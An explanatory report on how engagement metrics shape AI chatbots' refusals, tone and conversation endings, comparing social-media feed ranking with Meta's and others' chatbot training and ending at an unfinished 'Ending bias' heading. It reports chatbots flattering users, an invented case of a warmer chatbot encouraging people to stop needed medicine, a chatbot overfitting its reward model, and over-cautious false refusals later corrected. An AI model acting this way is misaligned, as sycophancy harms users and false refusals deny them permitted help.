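# How commercial pressure for engagement shapes refusals, tone and conversation endings in AI chatbots

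## How usage numbers reach a chatbot's behaviour

The companies behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the AI characters on Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp track engagement metrics, which include how many people use the product, how often they come back and how long they stay. Staff consult these metrics when they decide how a chatbot should behave. The worry is that a company trying to raise them will end up with a chatbot that flatters people, agrees to requests it should refuse, or makes it awkward to leave.

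AI companies count users partly because usage can lead to revenue. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a "flywheel" in which better models bring wider adoption and adoption brings revenue. The link is indirect, though, and in December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that user numbers would no longer be the company's main measure. "Time-discounted revenue" (expected future income, marked down the later it arrives) would replace them ahead of a planned stock-market listing, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). Brockman called weekly users a proxy, one step away from income, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting on the memo. The company still plans to increase its number of weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.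 That is unsurprising, since subscriptions and advertising both depend on people coming back.

### What companies count

Daily active users are the distinct users who did something in the product on a given day, and weekly active users are those who did so over seven days. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use counted logged-in people by their login and everyone else by browser cookies, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out, so someone with two accounts can be counted twice. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many separate people that is.

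Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. Next-day retention, or D1, is the share who return the day after. Definitions vary more for longer gaps. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chatbot that answers questions about sports data, counts users towards seven-day retention only if they return exactly seven days after first using it. Another company might count any return within the week, which would give a much higher figure for the same users.

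Session length measures one sitting, in minutes or in messages. Thumbs-up data come from the buttons beside a response. Unlike the other counts, they record the user's judgement, but that judgement is skewed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's account of training its AI characters, reports that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thank-yous and goodnights are common. A model that learns to predict thumbs-ups from such data learns to favour flattery. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

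### Training a version and choosing one to release

Developers start with a model already trained on a large amount of text, then train it further on examples of good responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals is used to score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the qualities the company's reward signals are meant to measure: whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the final model behaves.

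Companies cannot ask real users to grade every response in training, so developers build a reward model, a second model that predicts what people would prefer or do. One of Meta's turns a usage measure into a score for each reply by estimating how likely the user is to send another message within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues call this estimate p(continue) and used it to help select responses for the chatbot to learn from.

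Training yields many candidate versions. Staff put them through fixed sets of test questions, talk to them, check them for safety and try the promising ones on a small share of users, which is roughly the sequence OpenAI describes for ChatGPT. The trial on users is an A/B test. The company randomly gives some people the new version (the test arm) and others the current one (the control arm), then compares what the two groups do. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference too large to be a fluke must come from the version itself. Meta typically gives each arm 10% of traffic and reads the results after a week. It reports them as lift:

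lift (%) = 100 × (test average ÷ control average − 1)

Meta calculates this for "breadth", roughly how regularly people show up, and for "depth", how much they do once there.

Unlike these comparisons, a safety gate is a test that a new version must pass before release, whatever its engagement numbers. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash. Slingshot first rejects any candidate that does worse on its safety or sycophancy checks, then promotes the remaining candidate with the largest gain in next-day retention. The order matters because if safety and retention were combined in a weighted average, a large enough gain in retention could outweigh a decline in safety.

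### Four routes from a number to a behaviour

Usage numbers affect a chatbot's behaviour most directly through the reward used in training. If users give flattering replies more thumbs-ups, and thumbs-ups increase the reward, training makes flattery more common, even if nobody decided that the chatbot should flatter people.

Usage numbers can also shape a chatbot's behaviour after training, when developers use them to choose which version to release. Suppose a team builds three candidates without considering engagement and releases the one that brings the most people back the next day. Luck plays a large part in any single choice, but if the team repeats this every few weeks for a year, the chatbot will drift towards whatever brings people back, much as if retention had been the training reward.

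Companies also shape a chatbot's behaviour through written rules: policies on what it may discuss and how it should sound, guidelines for the people who label training examples, and a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Managers who think refusals or lectures are driving users away can relax these rules. Such a change may leave a written record, but the motive is harder to establish because a rule can change for several reasons at once. Slingshot is unusually explicit about its motive, rewriting Ash's system prompt with next-day retention as the stated target.

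The remaining route is to change the product around the model rather than the model's conversational style. Nie and colleagues report that when Meta let its characters draw pictures on request, engagement breadth rose 1.7% over a text-only version. The next version, which let the model send pictures unasked, added another 2.1%, but it also included other improvements. A metric can also give a company a reason to withhold a feature. In August 2025 OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to take a break during long sessions, a feature that a company judging itself by minutes of use would be tempted to leave out.

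### Refusals, tone and endings

Three design choices are especially exposed to this kind of pressure. A refusal is a response that declines a request. Tone is how warmly or critically the chatbot speaks, and it most often goes wrong by becoming sycophantic. Endings cover whether the chatbot lets the user go or asks another question once they have said goodbye or got what they came for.

The company's rules require some refusals, but others are defects. If someone asks how to kill a frozen program on a computer and the chatbot declines because of the word "kill", that is a false refusal. The rules allow the request, so the response is a defect and the company should fix it. If someone asks for help poisoning a relative, the rules require the chatbot to refuse.

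Mistaken refusals and correct ones look the same in a usage log. Each appears as a message, a short reply and a user who closed the app. A team that counts only whether users stayed will record the same improvement whether it fixes the mistaken refusals or weakens the rule behind the correct ones, and it may not know which it has done. To find out, someone has to check the refusals against the rules. Conversation endings are ambiguous in a similar way, since a conversation that stops after one answer may have failed or gone perfectly.

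### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company tests a warmer version of its chatbot, which more often goes along with users who want to stop taking prescribed medicine. All the numbers below are invented.

| Invented figures | Current version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the arm | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Returned the next day | 40,000 (40.0%) | 40,800 (40.8%) |
| Stopped needed medicine on the chatbot's encouragement | 70 (0.07%) | 140 (0.14%) |

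Retention is 0.8 percentage points higher with the warmer version, a relative increase of 2.0%. If the two versions were equally good at bringing people back, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in three thousand tests. By the usual standards, this is enough evidence to conclude that the warmer version retains more users.

The number of people harmed has doubled from 70 to 140, but the retention figure doesn't show this. Even if all 70 of the additional people harmed had given up on the chatbot, retention would have dropped by at most 0.07 of a point, less than a tenth of the gain. If they came back for more advice, they are part of the gain. The test is large enough to detect the increase in harm, which is even harder to attribute to chance than the rise in retention, so anyone who had counted the people harmed would have found it. At the same rates, releasing the warmer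 version to 100 million people would lead 800,000 more of them to return the next day and 70,000 more to come to harm.

Harm may go unmeasured because it is harder to track than return visits, which software logs automatically. Measuring harm requires a definition, a person or program to review the conversations, and often a wait of weeks after the test has closed. Zhu and colleagues give a similar reason for steering Ash by retention rather than by a depression questionnaire. Retention is recorded automatically, whereas surveys burden users and many drop out.

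Companies can remedy this by tracking guardrail metrics, which are numbers a team watches for damage while it tries to raise another number. *A/B Agent* (2026) gives an example from online selling. One variant raised the value of sales by 2.6% and had the largest gain in clicks of any variant tested, but every guardrail metric got worse. The damage was visible because the test tracked those metrics, and the AI agent devising the variants kept adjusting the designs until one improved both sales and every guardrail metric.

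### The innocent reading

People also return to products because they are useful. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It says the company tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that the product is worth coming back to. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account, but some evidence is consistent with it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that most conversations are about everyday tasks, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people bring ChatGPT a broader range of tasks the longer they use it.

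Better evidence comes from a randomised test outside chatbots. *SERM* (2026) reports that when a search engine's results became more relevant, 14-day retention rose by 0.04% and negative feedback from users fell by 1.2%. The retention gain is tiny, but its combination with fewer complaints is hard to explain except by a better product. *Sports Agent* reports a much larger effect, with seven-day retention reaching 2.39 times its earlier level after an upgrade. That result deserves less weight because it compares July with October, and the sporting calendar could account for some of the difference.

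Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* takes a warier view. It argues against putting advertisements in Claude because they would give the company a reason to increase time spent and return visits, which "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful", and because the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic was promoting its own business model, but the argument is still valid. Retention counts everyone who came back, whatever their reason, and measuring it more precisely would not separate those reasons. That requires a second measurement, such as complaints, accuracy or a count of harms.

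A rising usage number and a change in a chatbot's behaviour can therefore sit side by side without one having caused the other. Four questions help to tell:

1. Which number was in play? A company that judges itself by minutes of use has a reason to prolong conversations that a company watching weekly returns may not have.
2. What did the company decide? There should be an identifiable act, such as a new reward signal, a release, an edited rule or a feature added or dropped.
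3. Who says so? Companies disclose selectively. Employees who talk to reporters may have seen only part of a decision, and plaintiffs choose the documents that help their case. Experiments can show that an effect exists without showing that any company acted on it.
4. What else could explain it? A looser rule may be a repair of false refusals, and a warmer tone may be what users needed. Cost, competition and fear of lawsuits also change chatbots.

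## Social-media feeds ranked by engagement

Social-media companies faced this problem well before chatbot companies did, and people who worry about chatbots often cite the social-media companies' record. A feed is the stream of posts or videos that someone sees on opening an app. An app has far more of these than anyone could look at, so a ranking system orders them, usually by predicting what each person will click on, watch or reply to.

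### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Before 2012 YouTube designed its suggestions to produce views, so a video did well if people clicked on it, even if they then stopped watching. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and suggestive preview pictures. In 2012 YouTube told them it would now favour the videos people spent time watching. It applied this new measure, called watch time, first to suggested videos and later to search results, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported.

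YouTube changed its ranking to reduce clickbait and to win some of the hours that households spent watching television. It told uploaders that more time spent watching their videos meant more revenue for them. Watch time then grew by 50% a year by the company's own count, according to Business Insider. It is impossible to say how much of that growth came from the ranking change, since people were watching more video on their phones anyway.

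Ranking by watch time penalised videos with misleading thumbnails, but it treated an hour of conspiracy theory that people watched to the end the same as a good documentary. Fortune (2019) reported that by 2019 critics inside and outside YouTube were objecting to what the metric rewarded, and that the company was working on a replacement called "quality watch time". The choice of metric affected how YouTube paid staff and built its recommendation software. A spokeswoman said only that the company used many metrics.

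Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, explained in 2021 that the company had also begun surveying some viewers about videos they had watched, and counted the time as "valued" only if they gave four or five stars out of five. Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube used the answers it received to train a model that predicted everyone else's. Chatbot developers use reward models in much the same way.

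### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook is the best-documented case because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. According to CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, those documents show that in late 2017 people were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. That December, the company drew up a plan to rank the feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

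In Facebook's public explanation, *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, wrote that Facebook would give priority to posts that started conversations between people who cared about each other. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall as a result. Facebook was therefore prepared to lose some viewing time while it tried to reverse a decline in interaction, and it may well have believed that interaction was better for people than passive scrolling.

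An internal note set out the points for the first half of 2018, as CNN reported:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A message or reshare also counted as significant if it contained a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a five-word comment between strangers could earn nine points.

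To rank a feed this way, the system has to predict how likely each interaction is. Suppose a holiday photo has a 60% chance of getting a like from a given user and a 2% chance of getting a significant comment. Ignoring closeness, its expected score is 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.2 points. A post insulting a political party has a 10% chance of a like, a 10% chance of an angry face and a 15% chance of a significant comment, for a score of 0.1 + 0.5 + 4.5, or 5.1 points. This example uses Facebook's weights with invented probabilities. The insult scores more than four times as high as the photo, even though the user is much less likely to like it, because the formula gives a furious comment the same 30 points as a kind one.

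A Facebook employee warned early on, in an internal document, that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. Jonah Peretti, who ran BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in an email obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021). He wrote that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. The Journal noted that BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the matter. Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and found that misinformation and violent or toxic material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe also told the company that they had become more negative to suit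 the algorithm.

Outside evidence was consistent with this. A 2019 report, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), found that articles on abortion, religion and guns became more prominent after the change and that the angry face dominated the reactions on many pages. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, though, because American politics was getting angrier for other reasons. In a statement carried by Canal Meio, Facebook said it had tested several versions before launch and kept revising the formula in response to research and user feedback.

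Some of those revisions addressed the problem directly by lowering the value of emoji reactions in steps. In September 2020, Facebook cut the angry face to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two points each. The Washington Post, reporting on the same documents, wrote that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. If that is right, Facebook had for years kept a weight that did not increase activity.

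A second fix, reducing the ranking boost for posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares, met more resistance. Facebook reduced the boost for health and civic information in spring 2020, as *How Facebook Fills the Feed* also records. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing it more widely. According to the Journal, she wrote to colleagues that April that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI. The evidence for his reasoning is her account of a meeting. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

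### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made a better-controlled comparison than Facebook's critics could. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and covered the page so that nobody could read them in advance. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets in shuffled order. Because each participant rated both sets, differences between participants, such as how many angry people they follow, cannot explain the results.

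The ranking still picked tweets whose authors expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually vary), and among political tweets the gap was 0.75. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents were each higher by 0.24. After reading the tweets, readers felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side.

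Participants in the study also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, they rated Twitter's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, so the study doesn't prove that engagement ranking generally gives users what they don't want. But they rated Twitter's choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site.

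Readers reported feeling happier with the engagement feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that happiness would rise and the other three emotions would fall, because Twitter tested its ranking on user retention and they thought people would return to a site that cheered them up.

The researchers then simulated an alternative, re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much that person wanted to see them. Anger and partisanship fell, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. A modified version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets did better, cutting hostility without leaving people with more tweets from their own side. Asking users what they like is better than counting what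 they do, but people also like to hear that they are right, and that preference makes a chatbot sycophantic.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling past them. A momentary change in feeling also does not imply a lasting one. Milli and colleagues cite a large study of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking that found no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

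### Fewer notifications, more use

Another Facebook experiment found that users' interests and the company's agreed in the long run. Notifications bring people back to an app immediately, and when Facebook sent a test group only a few, people were more satisfied but used the app less. The data scientists suspected that this trade-off would not last, so they ran the test for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end the test group was using Facebook more than people who received the normal number of notifications. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) attributes this to people opening the app of their own accord once it interrupted them less.

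Instagram's older system sent the alerts that people were most likely to click. But someone who opens Instagram twenty times a day will click on many alerts and would have opened the app without them. Meta (2022) built a model to estimate how much each alert affected engagement, and sent only those with a large effect. Instagram then sent substantially fewer alerts, and engagement did not decline.

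Meta chose to publish both results, and companies rarely publicise tests in which treating users well lost them money. Unwanted alerts are also an easy case because hardly anyone enjoys them, so the results don't show that outrage or flattery, which people do enjoy, would also stop benefiting a company over time. The finding about time is harder to dismiss. Nie and colleagues report that Meta usually reads its chatbot tests after a week, and a test of that length would have led Facebook to keep sending the extra notifications.

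### The court findings of 2026

In 2026 American courts began to rule on whether companies had designed these products to be addictive. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a young woman who had used their platforms. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube for failing to warn of the risks, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

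Both companies rejected the verdict. Google's spokesman said YouTube was a streaming platform and "not a social media site", Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and by mid-July both had appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The $6 million is trivial to companies of this size, but Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) reported that thousands of similar suits were pending. The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on 2 November, Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens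 during trial* (2026) reported.

In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties in March after finding that the company had misled the public about safety. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Volack and Zahn (2026) report in *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* that he found Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. Tech Policy Press quotes him calling the platforms "a significant contributing cause" of the state's teenage mental-health crisis.

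The judge limited minors to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and ordered Meta to hide their like counts by default and to restrict its AI chatbots. But he did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendations, because competitors use the same features and he reasoned that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

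These rulings establish legal responsibility, subject to appeal. They are much weaker evidence about which design choice causes the harm, because a jury decides whether a company is liable for a particular person's injuries and doesn't test the effect of individual features such as autoplay. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for any one feature will look weaker than the evidence for the combination.

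### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

A feed ranks what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own words. Facebook's formula could promote angry posts, but it affected what people wrote slowly and indirectly, because publishers and politicians had to notice what did well and make more of it. Training changes a chatbot's replies directly. If training rewards flattery, the next version can flatter every user from the day of its release. This direct control also makes problems easier to fix, since a company that dislikes its chatbot's manner can retrain it without persuading millions of people to post differently.

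The findings about anger probably do not apply to chatbots. Outrage does well on a feed because it gives a crowd something to argue about, but most chatbot conversations involve one person. Agreement is more likely to hold that person's interest, but testing this would require experiments on chatbots, because the Twitter results cannot settle it.

The money differs as well. An advertising-funded feed can show more advertisements the longer someone scrolls, and one more post costs almost nothing to display. Many chatbots charge a flat monthly fee, while every reply uses expensive computing. Ignoring fixed costs, what a company earns from one user in a month is:

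earnings = subscription fee + (advertising income per reply − cost per reply) × number of replies

If a company charges $20 a month for a chatbot without advertising, and each reply costs it one cent, it keeps $15 from a user who receives 500 replies in a month and loses $10 on one who receives 3,000. Such losses can happen in practice. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers were using it more than expected. A company in that position has no financial reason to prolong a conversation and some reason to end it.

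The cost of replies removes much of a company's incentive to lengthen subscribers' conversations, but the company still has an incentive to bring subscribers back, because people in the habit of using a product every day are less likely to cancel. Flattery might serve that purpose just as well. Free users pay no fee, so without advertising a company pays for their replies in the hope that some will subscribe or that a growing audience will impress investors.

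These figures also change quickly. If the cost of a reply falls to a tenth of a cent, the company keeps $17 from the heavy user in the example instead of losing money. If advertising then brings in more per reply than the reply costs, every extra message adds to earnings, as extra time on a social-media feed does. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

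The problem Stepanov's proposal ran into at Facebook could arise at any company that uses a usage metric to decide what to release, whatever its source of revenue. Facebook had adopted MSI to encourage better conversations, but two years later a fix for bad ones had to avoid lowering MSI. Slingshot's procedure for its mental-health chatbot reverses that order, testing for safety first and retention second. Other chatbot companies could do the same, whether they rely on subscriptions or advertising.

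Outsiders will find it harder to check whether they do. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, notes that researchers can study a feed from outside by collecting what it shows people, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Milli and colleagues needed a browser extension and public tweets. To repeat their study on chatbots, researchers would have to ask people for their private conversations.

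## Meta's AI characters, trained for engagement

People who use Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger can chat with AI characters, some of which other users have designed. *CharacterFlywheel*, which Nie and colleagues at Meta published in March 2026, is the fullest public account of a company training a chatbot for engagement. It covers 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta built seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025. Nie and colleagues write that their "primary focus is on engagement rather than utility", but they are describing their own employer's product and chose what to publish.

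Chai Research, whose app offers chatbot friends, mentors and fictional characters, had tried a simpler method earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how a reward model was trained on signs of interest, such as whether the user replied. The chatbot then wrote several candidate responses to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Chai used the scores to choose among the chatbot's responses, whereas Meta used similar scores to retrain the chatbot itself.

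### How Meta trains each version

At the start of each round, Meta samples users' chats with the characters, screens them for safety and identifying details, and adds chats held by its own staff and by experts. At each turn of an annotation chat, an annotator sees two candidate responses and picks the more engaging one. Annotators also mark responses that break the character's instructions and rewrite some of them. Meta always asks them about false refusals.

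Meta trains reward models on these choices. One type scores a single response, and another compares two. Separate models predict whether users will keep chatting, press a heart or a thumb, or comment on the response.

The reward models go out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of the live-chat comparisons from its own batch, but on only 50% to 51% of those from the next three batches, where guessing would score 50%. Meta therefore has to keep collecting new conversations and retraining the reward models.

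The chatbot then writes several responses to each of a new set of user messages. A reward model scores them, and Meta keeps the best one as a training example if its score passes a threshold, a method called rejection sampling. Meta mixes these examples with safety data, general training data and examples aimed at known faults, and trains its Llama 3.1 model to imitate the mixture. To fix urgent safety or style problems, Meta adds a small round of training on pairs of better and worse responses.

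The last training stage, reinforcement learning, scores only the chatbot's next response without simulating the rest of the conversation, so it cannot directly teach the chatbot a tactic that raises engagement ten messages later. Recent conversations were much more useful for this stage than old ones. In an A/B test, a model trained on messages sent to the latest version achieved 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained on messages sent to earlier versions.

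Before release, a version must pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful responses. Nie and colleagues do not give the pass marks. Versions that pass go into the seven-day A/B test.

### What breadth and depth measure

Breadth is the share of days on which the average user was active. Let Y(i, d) be 1 if user i engaged with the characters on day d and 0 otherwise. With n users in an arm of the test and D days, and with Σ standing for a sum:

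breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ [(1/D) × Σ_d Y(i, d)]

Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. Let S(i) be the amount for user i over the whole test, for instance the number of messages sent, and let A(i) be 1 if S(i) is above zero and 0 otherwise:

depth = Σᵢ S(i) ÷ Σᵢ A(i)

Suppose each arm has only five users, using invented numbers throughout. Over seven days, users of the current version are active on 7, 3, 2, 0 and 0 days and send 70, 20, 10, 0 and 0 messages. Users of the new version are active on 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0 days and send 72, 26, 10, 4 and 0 messages.

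| Invented example | Current version | New version | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 12 ÷ 35 = 34.3% | 14 ÷ 35 = 40.0% | +16.7% |
| Depth | 100 ÷ 3 = 33.3 messages | 112 ÷ 4 = 28.0 messages | −16.0% |

Depth falls even though the new version's users send 12% more messages in total, because the new version attracted a fourth, light user who brought down the average. Conversely, a version that drives light users away will raise depth. Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start, but depth counts only people who engaged, and the version itself can affect who does. Meta reports both measures, which makes this effect easier to spot.

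### Results of the eight releases

The table gives Meta's results for every version released after launch. The win rate is how often a reward model rated the new version's response above the previous version's when both answered the same messages. An asterisk marks a lift whose 95% confidence interval includes zero, so chance could easily account for it.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user chats | Win rate, internal chats |
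|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

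Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as gains. That count is generous because it includes version 8, which had slightly lower breadth and higher depth, with neither difference clear. By a stricter count, six versions had at least one clear gain and four improved on both measures, which is still far more than chance would produce. Version 14 did best on breadth, with a margin of error of about ±2.4 percentage points.

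It is harder to say how much of these gains came from training. Versions 9 and 10 also introduced the picture features, which may explain most of their gains in breadth. Version 13 followed the failed version 12, so a little of its gain in depth was probably recovery from that failure.

Multiplying the eight lifts together gives a total gain of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Those totals would be right only if every gain lasted beyond its one-week test and carried over to the next version, which Nie and colleagues did not check. Overall engagement with the characters rose during these months, but they caution that the model updates were not the only cause.

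### Why version 12 failed

Before release, the reward model scored version 12 above version 11 in 70.7% of comparisons on chats from the public, the highest win rate of any version. But in the A/B test, engagement breadth did not change and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the chatbot to the reward model.

A reward model learns from a limited set of conversations. It is fairly reliable on responses like those it has seen but unreliable on others, and it scores some responses too high. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, whether or not they deserve the score. Suppose responses containing "OMG" did slightly better in the training data. The reward model would score such responses slightly higher, the chatbot would learn to use "OMG" constantly, and the score would keep rising after users had tired of it. Meta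 found its characters overusing "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", though it does not specifically blame those phrases for version 12.

Version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons in the internal chats, which was a warning sign. It had improved on conversations like those in the user data used to train the reward model, but got worse on others. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two win rates as a danger sign and caps reward-model win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

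The evidence for that ceiling is weak. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but their appendix gives version 14, one of the most successful releases, a win rate of 68.1% on user chats. They may have meant the other type of reward model, which compares responses in pairs and put version 14 at 64.0%. But that model put version 12 only just over the limit, at 66.8%. The gap between win rates on user and internal chats distinguishes the failed release more clearly, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release. Either rule could turn out to be wrong, because there was only one failure to learn from.

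The ceiling also protects engagement more than it protects users. It guards against a chatbot that scores well on the reward model but bores people. A chatbot that flattered people and brought them back could still pass, with a modest win rate and good A/B test results.

### Fewer refusals and less lecturing

Meta tracked refusals and tone alongside engagement, mostly by having an AI model judge samples of responses. Nie and colleagues write that false refusals in user chats fell from over 20% to under 5%, but their appendix lists 48.8% for version 9, 14.9% for version 14 and 20.4% for version 15. The appendix is probably more reliable, because the percentage changes in the text can be recalculated from its figures, although the text sometimes attaches a change to the wrong measure. For example, the 238.5% change reported in the text for emojis is the appendix's increase in responses containing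 lists. False refusals fell by more than half on either set of figures.

The appendix also shows that, before launch, false refusals in internal chats rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then declined. Nie and colleagues describe such episodes as over-cautious safety tuning that later versions corrected. The correction was therefore a response to measured false refusals, which are a better reason to relax a chatbot than a fall in usage would be.

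Preachy responses, which moralise or lecture, fell from 26.9% to 18.6% between version 3 and version 6, all before launch. Responses with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% to 63.0% by version 8. A separate measure, the share of responses that were not preachy, continues after launch, but most of its rise came earlier. It went from 76.3% in version 4 to 90.9% in version 7, and reached 94.9% in version 11. Meta's choice among later releases therefore cannot explain most of the change. The more likely causes are annotators' judgements of what was engaging and deliberate corrections by staff.

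False refusals and preachy responses did not always rise and fall together. Between versions 4 and 5, false refusals in internal chats rose sharply while preachy responses fell from 23.4% to 15.9%. Fewer false refusals did not always bring more engagement either. Version 12 had fewer than version 11, but people used it less.

Tone can also drift without any reward for it. Meta removed every emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not earn a higher score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues found that the chatbot copies and amplifies the style of earlier messages in a conversation. To fix such a habit, developers have to clean up the training conversations as well as the reward.

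Meta arguably improved its characters in these respects. A refusal or a lecture about violence doesn't help someone who asks a pirate character to describe a sword fight. The characters also became better at following their creators' instructions. Breaches, which included refusing to discuss permitted topics, fell from 26.6% of responses in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that Ella Irwin, Meta's head of generative AI safety, argued in March 2025 that guardrails across the industry had been an "overcorrection", though she added that the alternative was "not a free-for-all".

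Greater positivity is harder to judge, because a cheerful response can be honest and none of the response measures Nie and colleagues report would distinguish cheerfulness from flattery.

### Ending bias

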